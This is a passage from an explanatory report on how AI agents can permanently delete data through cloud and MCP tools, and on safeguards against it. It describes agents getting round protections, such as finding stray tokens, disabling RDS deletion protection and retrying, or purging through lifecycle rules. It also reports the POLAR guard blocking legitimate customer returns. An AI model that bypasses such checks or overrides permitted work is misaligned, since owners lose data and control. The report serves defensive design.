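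Other settings give a better result. The UK's Ministry of Justice has written instructions for staff who find that Terraform has replaced their database with an empty one. In its setup, Terraform makes a final snapshot, which RDS treats as a manual one, and staff restore from that. During the restore, they have to set Terraform to skip final snapshots, because otherwise it tries to make a second snapshot with the same name and fails. The last step is to remove that setting, because a team that leaves it in place will have no final snapshot the next time.

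### Versions in Amazon S3

Companies keep photos, logs, documents and exported databases in object storage services such as Amazon S3 (Simple Storage Service). S3 stores each file as a named object in a container called a bucket. Deleting or overwriting an object is permanent unless the bucket's owner has turned on versioning, which makes S3 keep every saved version and give each one an ID.

According to AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket*, when a bucket has versioning on and a delete request includes only an object's name, S3 puts a delete marker on top of the existing versions and keeps them all. If the request also includes a version ID, S3 permanently deletes that version.

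Suppose the veterinary practice keeps its price list, `prices.csv`, in such a bucket, and saved it in January (v1), March (v2) and June (v3). Real version IDs are long strings of letters and numbers.

| Request | What S3 still has | What somebody opening `prices.csv` gets |
|---|---|---|
| Delete `prices.csv` | v1, v2, v3 and a delete marker | A "not found" error |
| Delete `prices.csv`, then delete the marker by its ID | v1, v2 and v3 | The June prices |
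| Delete `prices.csv`, version v3 | v1 and v2 | The March prices |
| Delete v1, v2 and v3 by their IDs | Nothing | A "not found" error |

The third request is probably the hardest to notice, because it produces no error and the practice starts charging its clients the March prices. The first and last requests produce the same error, so the practice can't use it to tell whether the price list is recoverable. AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning* advises turning on "Show versions" in the console, which reveals any marker and the versions beneath it. A program can check by requesting a particular version ID.

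Undoing a plain deletion means deleting the marker, which is risky for an agent because AWS uses the same command to remove a marker and to permanently delete a version. Only the ID differs. If an agent trying to restore the price list supplies the ID of v3 instead of the marker's, it permanently deletes the version it was supposed to restore. In the console, a person has to type "permanently delete" before deleting a version, but the API has no such step.

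Old versions cost money, so many owners set lifecycle rules that remove them automatically. To keep large buckets fast, AWS suggests a rule that removes a version 30 days after it stops being the current one. Suppose the practice has that rule, saved v3 on 1 June, and an agent makes a plain deletion on 20 July. The rule already removed v1 in April and v2 at the start of July, so only v3 is left, and the rule will remove it around 19 August. An agent with permission to edit these rules could also make S3 permanently erase old versions without sending any delete requests itself.

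An owner can also suspend versioning. S3 then saves each new object with the version ID "null". According to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*, a plain deletion removes the null version and puts a delete marker in its place, so the contents of that version are lost. An object can therefore have a delete marker even when there is nothing left to restore.

S3 only deletes empty buckets, and this restriction saved the re:Post developer's files. But an agent told to delete a bucket will get an error if any old versions remain, and it might take the obvious next step of deleting them all.

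### Soft delete in Google Cloud Storage and Azure

Google and Microsoft also offer versioning, and both add a soft delete that can cover the versions. In Google Cloud Storage, soft delete is on by default for every new bucket and keeps deleted or overwritten objects for seven days. The owner can choose any period from 7 to 90 days, or turn soft delete off. According to Google Cloud, nobody can permanently delete the object during that period, and a program can only list or restore it. Unlike S3's versioning alone, this meets the second recovery condition, that the credential used to delete the object can't also destroy the copy.

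A change to the soft delete policy affects only later deletions, so if an agent deletes a file and then turns soft delete off, soft delete still keeps the file for its seven days. But if the agent turns soft delete off first, waits for the change to take effect, which can take 30 seconds, and then deletes the file, soft delete does not keep it. Google Cloud's *Set and manage soft delete policies* shows that changing the policy requires permission to update the bucket's settings. Deleting the whole project, the account area that contains the buckets, also makes everything in it unrecoverable through soft delete.

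Soft delete may be off even where it is the default. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, switched it off on its customers' Google buckets because Google charges for storing the deleted data. Instaclustr already kept its own backups for seven days.

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, soft delete for blobs (objects) and containers (buckets) is on by default if the storage account was created in the Azure portal, a web dashboard, but not if it was created with PowerShell or Azure's own command line. An agent that creates an account with either of those tools will therefore leave soft delete off unless it runs another command to turn it on. Once on, soft delete covers deletions through the API as well as the portal, and owners can choose to keep deleted data for 1 to 365 days.

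Azure's soft delete for blobs doesn't cover the deletion of a whole container. Recovering a deleted container requires a separate setting, which Microsoft (2021) said was on by default, with a seven-day retention period, for new accounts created in the portal. Neither setting helps if somebody deletes the storage account itself.

Repeating a delete request in Azure doesn't shorten the retention period, but an agent that notices its mistake and uploads a replacement could destroy the recoverable copy. Azure has several types of blob, and Microsoft warns that if versioning is off, writing a new blob of a different type under a soft-deleted blob's name permanently deletes all the soft-deleted data.

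| | Amazon S3 versioning | Google Cloud Storage soft delete | Azure soft delete for blobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes | Only for accounts created in the portal |
| How long it keeps deleted data | Until a request or a lifecycle rule removes the version | 7 days, or up to 90 | 1 to 365 days, as the owner chooses |
| A deletion it doesn't cover | One that includes the version's ID | Deleting the project | Deleting the container or the storage account |

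### Calls that skip the waiting period

Some services delay deletion by default but accept a call that ends the delay. One example is AWS Secrets Manager, which stores passwords, keys and other credentials for programs. When a program deletes a secret, the service makes it unreadable at once but keeps it for 30 days, according to AWS's *DeleteSecret*. The caller can shorten this recovery window to as few as seven days. Another call can restore the secret until the window ends.

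If the caller adds the ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery parameter, there is no recovery window, and nobody can get the secret back. Forced deletion uses the same call and permission as recoverable deletion. In the console, a person has to enter a waiting period, and AWS directs customers who want immediate deletion to the command line.

AWS (2018) introduced forced deletion for automated jobs that delete secrets and create them again. A secret's name stays taken during the recovery window, so without forced deletion, a script that rebuilds a test system every night would fail on the second night. An agent that deletes a secret and can't create a new one under the same name can also force the deletion to free the name. This is harmless if the agent has the old value or no longer needs it. But if the secret was the only copy of a key that encrypts customer records, nobody can read those records again.

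Ordinary deletion gives people a good chance to notice, because any program that still needs the secret stops working immediately, while somebody can still restore it. The response also includes the date after which the secret can't be restored, so an agent that reads it can tell its user how long they have. AWS deletes replicas of a secret in other regions immediately, so they don't have this protection.

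Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's equivalent, separates deleting from purging. A delete request puts a secret, key or certificate into a soft-deleted state for 7 to 90 days, with 90 as the default. According to Microsoft, removing it sooner takes a second request, a purge, which needs its own permission. An agent with permission to delete but not to purge can't destroy the soft-deleted copy, much like an agent with a gmail.modify token. An optional setting, purge protection, blocks all purging, but it is off by default.

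People who set up an agent can easily undo this separation. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection* includes instructions for letting a program handle deleted secrets, which grant "Recover" and "Purge" together. Someone who follows them so that an agent can reverse its own mistakes also lets it make those mistakes permanent. Key Vault also reserves the names of soft-deleted items, so an agent that needs to reuse a name has a reason to purge. A person can purge from the Azure portal too, so in Key Vault the permission matters more than whether the portal or the API is used.

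## Checking an agent's tools before giving it delete access

An agent usually deletes through a tool with a name such as `delete_file` rather than calling the service itself. The program behind the tool, called a wrapper, sends whichever of the service's calls its developer chose, so knowing what the service's delete calls do is not enough to predict what the agent's deletion will do. Tool descriptions and labels can show which tools need a closer look, but the surest check is to delete something disposable with the agent's own tool and token, then try to recover it.

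### Google Drive wrappers that delete in different ways

Google Drive's API has one call for trashing a file and another for deleting it permanently. CData, which sells software that connects programs to data, uses one tool for both. According to CData's *DeleteResource* (2025), the tool sends a file to the trash, or deletes it permanently if it is already there. The agent supplies only the file's ID, and the response reports only whether the deletion succeeded. If the agent sends the same request twice, the first trashes the file and the second permanently deletes it, and both responses report success.

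An agent can easily repeat a delete request by accident, for example if the connection times out before the response arrives or if two agents work through the same list. If somebody has already trashed the file, one call is enough to delete it permanently. Suppose the receptionist at the veterinary practice trashes a price list but still means to check it. If an agent later finds the file's ID in an old list of documents to clear out and sends one delete request, the receptionist can no longer recover the price list from the trash.

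Workato, whose software automates office tasks, has two Drive wrappers that handle deletion differently. According to Workato's *Google Drive*, the "Delete file" action for automated workflows always deletes permanently. The company's server for agents has no tool for permanent deletion. Workato's *Google Drive MCP server* lists `trash_item` and `restore_item`, and gives "Delete the old draft document" as an example of a request for the trash tool. A test of one wrapper therefore doesn't show what the other does when asked to delete a file.

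Workato's server for agents has broader permissions than its tools need. By default, it requests Google's full "drive" scope, which allows permanent deletion. The lack of a permanent-delete tool therefore protects files only if the agent can't use the access token in some other way. The server can also connect through a service account, a Google account that belongs to a program instead of a person. Unless somebody names a user for it to act as, the agent works in the service account's own Drive, and a person won't find files deleted from that Drive in their own trash.

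Other wrappers leave the choice to the agent. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists a Google Drive tool by the developer Longtran2404 with an optional "permanent" setting. Glama's *delete_file* page describes the setting only as "Permanently delete the file" and lists no default. An agent that omits the setting will probably move the file to the trash, but the tool's description, "Delete a file from Google Drive", does not confirm this. Glama scores that description two out of five for disclosing the tool's behaviour.

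Glama's *google_drive_delete_file* describes a similar tool by another developer. Its setting has a clearer description, which mentions both the trash and permanent deletion, but again has no default. If the agent omits the setting, the tool passes the empty value to another function, so a reader has to find that function to learn where the file will go. Glama also lists a tool that requires the user to have used "an explicit delete verb". That rule concerns whether the agent should delete the file, and the tool's description doesn't mention the trash.

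A clearer design has a separate tool for each outcome. A Drive server on Glama offers `trash_file` and `permanently_delete_file`, with a warning that permanent deletion can't be undone. Glama's *delete_message* describes a Gmail tool that deletes a message "immediately and permanently", and the tool's code does call Gmail's permanent delete method. The same server also has a `trash_message` tool. Separate tools also let whoever sets up the agent withhold the permanent one, which is harder when permanent deletion is a setting inside a tool the agent needs.

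### What the MCP hints leave out

An MCP server can attach hints, formally called tool annotations, to each of its tools. The program that runs the agent, known as the client, can use them to decide when to ask the user for approval. The current Model Context Protocol schema defines four hints about behaviour:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the developer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
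| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes, not just additions | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no additional effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

A client that follows these defaults treats a tool without hints as possibly destructive and unsafe to repeat. In a March post, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes the defaults as deliberately cautious, but reports that many servers have no hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

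None of the hints covers where a deleted item goes, how long it stays there or who can restore it. The destructive hint doesn't distinguish the trash from permanent deletion either. The schema says a non-destructive tool makes only additive changes. Moving a file to the trash isn't additive, so on a strict reading `trash_file` and `permanently_delete_file` are both destructive. A developer might read the definition more loosely and mark `trash_file` as non-destructive, but the hint doesn't show which reading the developer used.

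Each hint also describes the tool as a whole, so a tool with a "permanent" setting has the same hints whether the setting is on or off. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposed letting servers describe a particular call before the client makes it. The proposal was still a draft in April 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*. The protocol's July 2026 revision kept the same four hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

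A wrong idempotent hint can turn a recoverable deletion into a permanent one. According to the project's March post, a client can conclude from the hint that a call is "Safe to retry on failure." Nuxt, which publishes a toolkit for building MCP servers, sets the hint to true in its example of a tool that deletes a user account, because deleting the same user twice has no additional effect. This is true of many deletions, but if a developer copies the example for a tool that works like CData's, a client may retry after a timeout and permanently delete a file that was already in the trash.

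Hints also don't restrict what a tool can do. The project warns that an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. In March 2026, no MCP client displayed the hints in its approval prompts, so a person asked to approve a deletion wouldn't have seen them. Developers can add their own metadata fields to a tool, such as a retention period, but ordinary clients ignore fields they don't recognise. A destructive hint is a good reason to investigate a tool, and a read-only hint from an unfamiliar developer is only a weak reason to skip that check.

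### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi tried to label what the hints omit. Their paper of November 2026 sorts tool calls into five classes, according to what somebody would have to do to undo them:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the person or program the agent acts for can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
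| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No action can reverse or make up for the effect | Never act without explicit authorisation |

By these definitions, moving a user's own private Drive file to the trash is probably R1. Sending an Outlook message to the Purges folder is R3 at best, since only an administrator might be able to recover it. If a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class.

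Unlike an MCP hint, a class can depend on a call's inputs. Each tool starts with the class of its broadest effect, and rules can then lower it for particular inputs. A Drive tool with a "permanent" setting could be R4 unless the agent explicitly turns the setting off. An unfamiliar tool is R4 by default. An entry can also include an undo period, which MCP hints can't.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change something are in R4, the irreversible class. That class also includes tools that send messages or publish information, so 115 is not a count of hard deletes.

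Waghmare and Sufi could compare their labels with the developers' hints for 481 of the tools. They converted the hints into classes by a fixed rule. Read-only tools became R0, other open-world tools became R4, and the remaining tools became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. The resulting class differed from their own label for 118 tools, about one in four. It was higher for 85 of these and lower for 33.

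If a client requires approval for tools rated R2 or higher, using the hints instead of the labels would add approval requests for 41 tools and remove them for 20. Ten tools labelled irreversible had hints that marked them as read-only. Some of the disagreement arises because the rule for converting hints to ratings can't produce R2, so none of the 13 tools labelled R2 could match.

The labels may not be right where they disagree with the hints, because they are drafts written with help from AI. To check them, Sufi reviewed 150 tools from all five classes and rated 148. Sufi rated the first nine individually, then approved AI-proposed ratings for the other 139 in batches. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were higher and six were lower.

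The disagreement was greatest for R1, the class in which an agent may change things without asking. Sufi's review kept only one of the 31 R1 labels and moved 15 tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The labels differ partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so the match rate of about 51% does not estimate the accuracy of all 536 labels. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a coauthor who approves an AI's suggestions is not an independent reviewer. The classes are a useful list of questions to ask about a tool, but an R1 label alone is not enough reason to let an agent delete data.

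### Testing whether an undo works

Waghmare and Sufi's recovery tests are stronger evidence than their labels because the tests changed test data and then tried to restore it. Restoring a whole saved file could erase later work, so the file tests included a more cautious method that restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. This method recovered the original in all four trials without a later edit. In the eight trials with a later edit, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. In another 12 trials, the system could not save a copy before the agent's edit, so it blocked the edit each time.

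The researchers also tested six tools for Git and for SQLite, a small database program. They used 16 scenarios, ran each with two sets of text, and got the same results when they repeated everything. A Git commit is a saved step in a project's history, and a soft reset moves the history back without changing the files. Staging selects the changes that will go into the next commit. The table shows the main results:

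| What the agent did | Attempted undo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Made a Git commit | Soft reset | Worked |
| Made a commit in the middle of a merge | Soft reset | The files came back, but Git lost its record of the unfinished merge |
| Made a commit, after which a colleague made another | Soft reset by one step | Removed the colleague's commit from the history and kept the agent's |
| Unstaged a partly staged file | Stage it again | Staged a different version |
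| Created a database table | Delete the table | Worked for a plain table; one with automatic numbering left an empty internal table behind |
| Created a table, to which somebody added a row | Delete the table | The database matched its original state, but the new row was gone |
| Changed a row | Database rollback | Did nothing, because the tool had already made the change final |
| Changed a row after saving the old value | Put back the old value only if nobody had changed the row since | Worked, and kept later changes to another row; if the same row had changed, undid nothing and left the later value in place |

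With the deleted row, someone who checked only whether the database looked as it did before the agent acted would conclude that the undo had worked. With the commit, the colleague's file stayed on the disk, but the project's history no longer included it. When the researchers added a check for later work, the system in both cases stopped before undoing anything.

The researchers also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium 158 and Firefox 160, but not in Safari 18.5. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor. The researchers controlled the browsers in different ways, which may explain part of the difference, but a label attached to "close tab" still can't cover every case.

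The tests used small files and databases on one computer to check particular claims about recovery. None covered what happens when a retention period ends or permissions change. They therefore can't show whether a deleted Drive file or cloud database is recoverable in a particular account. The only way to find out is to test recovery in that account.

### POLAR's search for a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that searches for a way to reverse an agent's action before allowing it. A person first writes rules about which tools reverse which. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR checks the current data, then works backwards through the proposed steps and looks for an inverse of each. It gives each inverse a score:

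- An exact inverse gets a score that reflects the rule-writer's confidence in it, up to 1.
- An inverse that works only under some condition gets a similar score if the condition holds, and 0 if it doesn't. A 30-day trash could be a rule of this kind.
- An action that partly makes up for the change gets a lower score, reduced for what remains lost, such as a cancellation fee.
- A step with no way back gets 0.

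POLAR gives the whole sequence its lowest score and blocks anything below 0.80. Suppose an agent tries to trash a file and email a client about it. If restoring the file scores 0.99 and the email scores 0, the sequence scores 0 and POLAR blocks it.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They ran six small or mid-sized models at each business and measured how well the agents completed their tasks. POLAR raised the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The largest gains were at the airline, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

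At the shop, five of the six models did worse. gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, saw its score fall from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, which customers legitimately ask for. The two strongest models also did worse at the airline.

The search for inverses may not explain the gains. In a separate test at the airline, Kang and colleagues removed the rules that POLAR needed to find inverses, so it refused almost every change. The agent's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full system. The difference is well within the margin of error, so refusing nearly everything worked about as well as searching for an inverse.

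The benchmark measures completed tasks, not prevented harm, and POLAR never carried out the inverse actions it found. It also relies on handwritten rules, so if a rule wrongly lists `restore_item` as the inverse of a tool that deletes permanently, POLAR will approve the deletion.

### How to run a trial deletion

A trial deletion tests the wrapper, the token, the account's settings and the people together. It needs someone who can run the agent and whoever would restore the data in a real emergency. The steps below work for files, email and most cloud storage.

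1. Make two disposable items of the kind the agent will handle, with the same owner, sharing and storage settings as the real ones. Save at least three versions of each where the service allows it, put a different line of text in each version, and let a scheduled backup run before saving the last one.
2. Ask the agent to delete one item, in the words a user would choose. Keep a log of the tool it called, the inputs and the response. Write down the time, because the retention period starts then.
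3. Look for the item in the trash, any hidden recovery store, the saved versions and the backups. Look again a few minutes later, since listings can take time to update.
4. Ask the person who would have to restore it to do so, with their own login and without help from whoever set up the test. Time this from the request until the item is usable.
5. Check which versions came back, whether the sharing settings survived, and whether the restoration overwrote anything newer.
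6. Delete the other item, then send exactly the same call again. Search each layer as before and restore whatever is left.
7. Record the results, along with the wrapper's version, the token's scope and the last date on which somebody could restore each copy.

If the tool has an optional setting for permanent deletion, the tester should try it on three separate items, with the setting on, off and omitted. The tester should also test deleting a folder separately, because this may affect files with different owners. For a database, the tester should create a small disposable one using the same method as for the real one, because Amazon RDS and Azure can apply different protections depending on the method.

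The trial should also show whether the agent's token can destroy the surviving copy. The safe way to test this is to try to permanently delete the disposable item using its ID. Emptying the trash would also work, but it is safe only in an empty test account.

It is best to run the trial several times with different wording, because an agent may choose `trash_file` when a user asks it to "tidy up" and `permanently_delete_file` when asked to "get rid of" something. A few trials still won't reveal rare behaviour, such as the roughly one in 15,000 permanent OneDrive deletions that left a copy in the recycle bin. Confirming the retention period takes longer, because somebody has to leave a deleted item alone and check on it shortly before the period ends.

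### A worked record for the veterinary practice

Suppose the veterinary practice wants an agent to tidy its Google Drive, and the agent's tool works like CData's. The practice uses a personal Google account, so no administrator can recover permanently deleted files. A separate program backs up the Drive at 02:00 every night and keeps each copy for 14 days. The agent's token doesn't give it access to the backup account.

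On Tuesday 1 December 2026, the tester creates two spreadsheets, Trial A and Trial B. The tester saves version 1 of each at 10:00 and version 2 at 16:00, then saves version 3 at 11:00 on Wednesday. That afternoon the agent deletes Trial A with one call and Trial B with two. The figures in this record are invented:

| | Trial A: one call | Trial B: the same call twice |
|---|---|---|
| Time of deletion | Wednesday 15:30 | Wednesday 15:40, repeated at 15:42 |
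| Tool's response | Success | Success both times |
| In the trash afterwards | Yes | No |
| In the nightly backup | Yes, version 2 | Yes, version 2 |
| Who restored it | The receptionist, from the trash | The practice manager, from the backup |
| Time to restore | 4 minutes | 50 minutes, including 35 spent finding the password |
| Versions recovered | 1, 2 and 3 | 2 only |
| Data lost | None | 13 hours 40 minutes |
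| Last date to restore | 1 January 2027 | 16 December 2026 |

The January deadline comes from Google's 30-day trash limit. Version 1 of Trial B is missing because version 2 replaced it before the nightly backup ran.

Data loss is measured as the time between the newest surviving copy and the deletion. For Trial B, that is 13 hours and 40 minutes, from 02:00 until the first call at 15:40. If the deleted file had been the real appointment book, only the opening hours in that period would matter. If the practice opens from 08:00 to 18:00, its 40 bookings a day average four an hour. It would have been open for 7 hours and 40 minutes by 15:40, so it would lose about 31 bookings.

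A deletion just before the next backup would lose nearly 24 hours of data, including all 40 of the day's bookings. If Wednesday's backup had failed unnoticed, the newest copy would have been from 02:00 on Tuesday, and the loss would have been 37 hours and 40 minutes of data, or about 71 bookings. Hourly backups would have limited the loss to about four bookings.

Restoring the file also takes time. At four bookings an hour, the practice would take about three more bookings while the manager looked for the password and ran the restoration. The receptionist would have to write these down and add them to the restored book afterwards.

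The practice should not let the agent use this tool on the appointment book, even though the single test deletion in Trial A was easy to reverse. Trial B shows that the agent's credential can also destroy the copy in the trash, so that copy fails the second recovery condition. The backup meets that condition, but its newest copy is too old for the appointment book, so it would fail the fifth.

The record applies only to the wrapper version, token and settings that the practice tested. A developer can change a tool's default behavior in an update without changing the tool's name, and a hosted server can update without the practice installing anything. The practice should repeat the trial after any change it learns of, and also on a schedule, because it may not learn of every change.

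## Safeguards that still apply when the agent uses the API

In the veterinary practice's trial, the agent could destroy the copy in the trash but not the one in the backup account, because its token did not work there. A dependable safeguard has to work even when the agent misreads its task, picks the wrong tool or finds a token that nobody meant it to have. Copies that the agent can't delete come closest to this, followed by permissions and delays that the service enforces. Trash commands and approval prompts catch everyday mistakes, but an agent can bypass them.

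### A separate account

A backup in a separate account, with its own login, survives anything the agent does with its ordinary token. But if the live system sends its own backups, it needs a credential for the backup account, and an agent that searches the disk for tokens, as the one at PocketOS did, might find that credential. Having the backup account fetch the copies from the live system with a read-only credential is safer. Where that isn't possible, the live system's credential should only be able to add objects, in storage that keeps the old version when something overwrites it.

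The practice would pay to store a second copy of its data and need a second login that somebody can find in an emergency. The arrangement fails if the copying program also copies deletions, or if it stops running and nobody notices.

Separate accounts can also keep test systems apart from live ones. Grigorev told Rootly he had seen no point in separate projects for development and production because he worked alone. He kept both in one Terraform state, so one `terraform destroy` deleted both. If production had been in an account that the agent had no credentials for, the same command would have failed there.

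### Object Lock and locked vaults

A lock stops people and programs from deleting a copy before a certain date, even if they have permission to delete other things in the same account. Amazon S3 offers this as Object Lock, which works only in buckets with versioning turned on. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, S3 rejects a request to delete a locked version by its ID. A delete request without a version ID still succeeds and adds a delete marker, so an agent can make a locked file seem to disappear until someone removes the marker.

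Object Lock has two modes. In compliance mode, nobody can delete a locked version or shorten the lock, not even the account's root user. The only way around it is to close the AWS account. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can override the lock, but only if the request includes a bypass header. The S3 console includes this header by default, but a program has to add it, so this is a rare case where a person using the console can delete something by accident more easily than an agent using the API.

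The usual setting is a default retention period for the bucket, in days or years. S3 counts it from when it saves each version, so old files are left unprotected. If the practice saves an X-ray on 1 January 2027 under a 30-day lock, an agent with permission to delete versions can erase it on 1 February. Variable retention, a newer option, keeps the file locked while an "event hold" is on and starts the 30 days only when somebody releases the hold. An agent that released the hold on 1 February could not delete the X-ray until 3 March, which gives somebody a month to notice.

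AWS Backup, a service that stores backups of databases and disks in containers called vaults, offers a similar lock. This command, adapted from an example by AWS, locks a vault in compliance mode:

```
aws backup put-backup-vault-lock-configuration \
  --backup-vault-name practice-backups \
  --changeable-for-days 3 \
  --min-retention-days 7 \
  --max-retention-days 30
```

For three days, the shortest grace period AWS allows, the customer can change or remove the lock. After that, neither the customer nor AWS can remove it while the vault holds backups. Without the `changeable-for-days` line, the command creates a governance lock, which users with enough permissions can remove at any time. Because including that optional line can make the lock impossible to remove, a person should run the command, not an agent.

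Locking a vault doesn't guarantee that its owner will have a usable backup. AWS Backup rejects any new backup whose retention period falls outside the vault's limits, so a schedule that keeps copies for 60 days would stop producing backups in this vault. If somebody closes the AWS account, AWS keeps the vault's contents for 90 days and then deletes them, even if the vault is locked. An agent might also block a restoration by disabling the machine image that a server backup needs, although somebody can enable it again.

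### Storage costs and duties to erase

AWS charges nothing for the vault lock, but the customer pays to store each backup until it expires. Suppose the practice's X-rays take up 200 GB and each daily backup is a full copy. Thirty days of backups would take 6 TB, and seven years of them, a period AWS mentions for financial records, would take about 511 TB. Backup programs that store only the changes need far less space. A mistake in the settings is a greater danger, because once the grace period is over, nobody can delete a backup set to last forever.

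An agent that can set locks could cause the same problem by locking thousands of temporary files for years. The practice can withhold the permission to set retention periods, or use a bucket policy to cap them. *How to enforce Minimum and Maximum Retention Periods*, a post on AWS's forum, describes how to impose such limits on backup vaults across an organisation. AWS also suggests testing a retention period in governance mode before using compliance mode.

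The law can be a stronger objection to a compliance lock than cost. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay", and the organisation normally has a month to respond. An organisation with a seven-year lock on its client database could not erase a client's data during that time without closing the account that holds it.

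A short lock usually avoids the conflict. Britain's data protection regulator accepts that erased data may remain in a backup until it is overwritten on the normal schedule, as long as the organisation doesn't use the data in the meantime and is open with the person about it. A lock of 14 or 30 days fits that approach. The practice would also have to keep a minimal list of completed erasures and apply it after every restoration, because restoring last week's database brings back the data of a client erased yesterday. When a lock ends, the version can be deleted but isn't removed automatically, so the bucket also needs a lifecycle rule to remove it.

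### Permission to trash but not to purge

Gmail's narrower scope, gmail.modify, lets an agent trash mail but not delete it permanently. Google tells programmers to request the full scope only if their app has to bypass the trash. But IMAP and SMTP, the older standards for reading and sending mail, work only with the full scope, according to the *Gmail API Scopes Reference*, a guide from EmailEngine, which makes software for connecting to mailboxes. An agent that connects to Gmail through an IMAP tool therefore has permission to delete mail permanently, even if it never needs to.

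If an administrator narrows an app's scopes, accounts that are already connected keep the scopes they were granted until the user authorises the app again. The administrator could therefore wrongly assume that the agent can no longer purge.

A preset called "read-only" can still allow some deletion. EmailEngine's read-only preset combines gmail.readonly with gmail.labels, which lets a program delete labels, Gmail's equivalent of folders. Deleting labels would not delete the messages, but the user could lose the way they were organized.

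Google Drive has no scope that separates trashing from permanent deletion, but shared drives have roles that do. According to Google's *Shared drives overview*, the fileOrganizer role (shown to users as Content manager) can move files to the trash, but only the organizer role (Manager) can delete them permanently. Only a Manager can move files out of the shared drive, according to Google's *How file access works in shared drives*. Without this restriction, an agent could move a file into its own Drive, become its owner and delete it permanently.

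The role belongs to an account rather than a token, so an agent that uses a Manager's account has a Manager's powers. The agent needs its own account with Content manager access. Whoever sets up the agent can check its permissions without deleting anything by using its token to request a file's canTrash, canUntrash and canDelete fields from Drive's API. These fields show what the current account may do with the file. canTrash and canUntrash should be true, and canDelete should be false.

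Shared drives require a paid Google Workspace plan, and each one holds at most 500,000 items, including those in the trash. An agent told to make room would have a reason to empty the trash, but it can't do so as a Content manager, so a person with the Manager role has to decide what to purge. The agent can still overwrite a file's contents.

### Denying deletion of S3 versions

In a versioned S3 bucket, an owner can let the agent delete objects by name but deny it s3:DeleteObjectVersion, the permission to delete a particular version. A plain deletion then leaves every version in place. A lifecycle rule can still delete old versions after 30 days, because bucket policies don't affect lifecycle rules, as AWS's *Managing the lifecycle of objects* confirms. A developer in *Prevent accidental deletions from s3 bucket* wanted this setup but worried that it would block such a rule.

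This keeps storage costs down, but an agent that can edit lifecycle rules could use them to purge versions. AWS's *Data Destruction* recommends denying s3:PutLifecycleConfiguration as well. The agent also shouldn't be able to suspend versioning or change the bucket's policy. Purges by a lifecycle rule are hard to trace because they don't appear in the object-level logs of CloudTrail, AWS's main record of API calls. AWS's *How S3 Lifecycle interacts with other bucket configurations* directs owners to S3's server access logs instead.

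Removing a delete marker also requires the denied permission, so the agent can't undo its own deletion that way and a person has to do it.

A deny rule can easily name the wrong permission. In *s3 content protection and deletion methods*, a user who wanted to protect data from administrators planned to use a governance lock and deny s3:GetBucketObjectLockConfiguration. That permission only covers reading the lock's settings. Changing them requires s3:PutBucketObjectLockConfiguration.

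### Delays and blocks in the service

When a service applies soft delete to every caller, as Railway now does for volumes deleted through its API, the agent doesn't have to choose the safer call. Azure Key Vault is the strictest example of the services described so far. Microsoft says that once soft delete is on for a vault, nobody can turn it off, and that the owner can choose the retention period only when creating the vault. Microsoft also says that giving the separate purge permission to a different person means any permanent deletion requires two people.

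Purge protection removes even that option. Once an owner turns it on with the `--enable-purge-protection` setting, nobody can purge a deleted key or vault before its retention period ends. Microsoft says this includes its own staff. The protection covers keys and secrets, but not the access roles assigned on a vault. If an agent deletes a whole vault and somebody recovers it, programs may still be locked out until an administrator recreates those roles.

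The main objection to a delay of this kind is that it disrupts scripts that delete and rebuild test systems, because a deleted vault's name stays taken until the period ends. These scripts usually need the name or the storage space back, and rarely need the old data to be gone at once. Giving each new test vault a different name solves the naming problem. If scripts need the space back or the data gone sooner, the owner can keep disposable systems in an account without locks or long delays, and use those protections only for live data.

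Purge protection can also delay compliance with an erasure request. Some organisations encrypt each client's data with a separate key, so that destroying the key makes every backup unreadable. With purge protection on, somebody could still recover the key for up to 90 days, so a vault for such keys needs a short retention period from the start.

Amazon RDS has a deletion protection setting that blocks deletion instead of delaying it. AWS (2018) announced it for the console, the command line and the API, and it would have made RDS reject Terraform's request to delete the DataTalks.Club database. But AWS also says that one call, modify-db-instance, turns the protection off without interrupting the database. An agent with an administrator's credentials could respond to the error by making that call and then repeating the deletion. To prevent this, the owner has to deny the agent permission to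 modify databases, which also stops it from resizing them.

An alert can at least help somebody notice sooner. Elastic's *AWS RDS DB Instance or Cluster Deletion Protection Disabled* describes a ready-made rule that reports when anyone turns off deletion protection. The agent may delete the database before a person reads the alert, but the owner would know to contact AWS Support straight away.

Deletion protection doesn't cover the database's contents, so an agent with a database login can still delete every table. On Aurora, Amazon's own database engine, the setting applies to the cluster as a whole, and according to AWS's *deletionProtection*, users can still delete individual database servers in a protected cluster.

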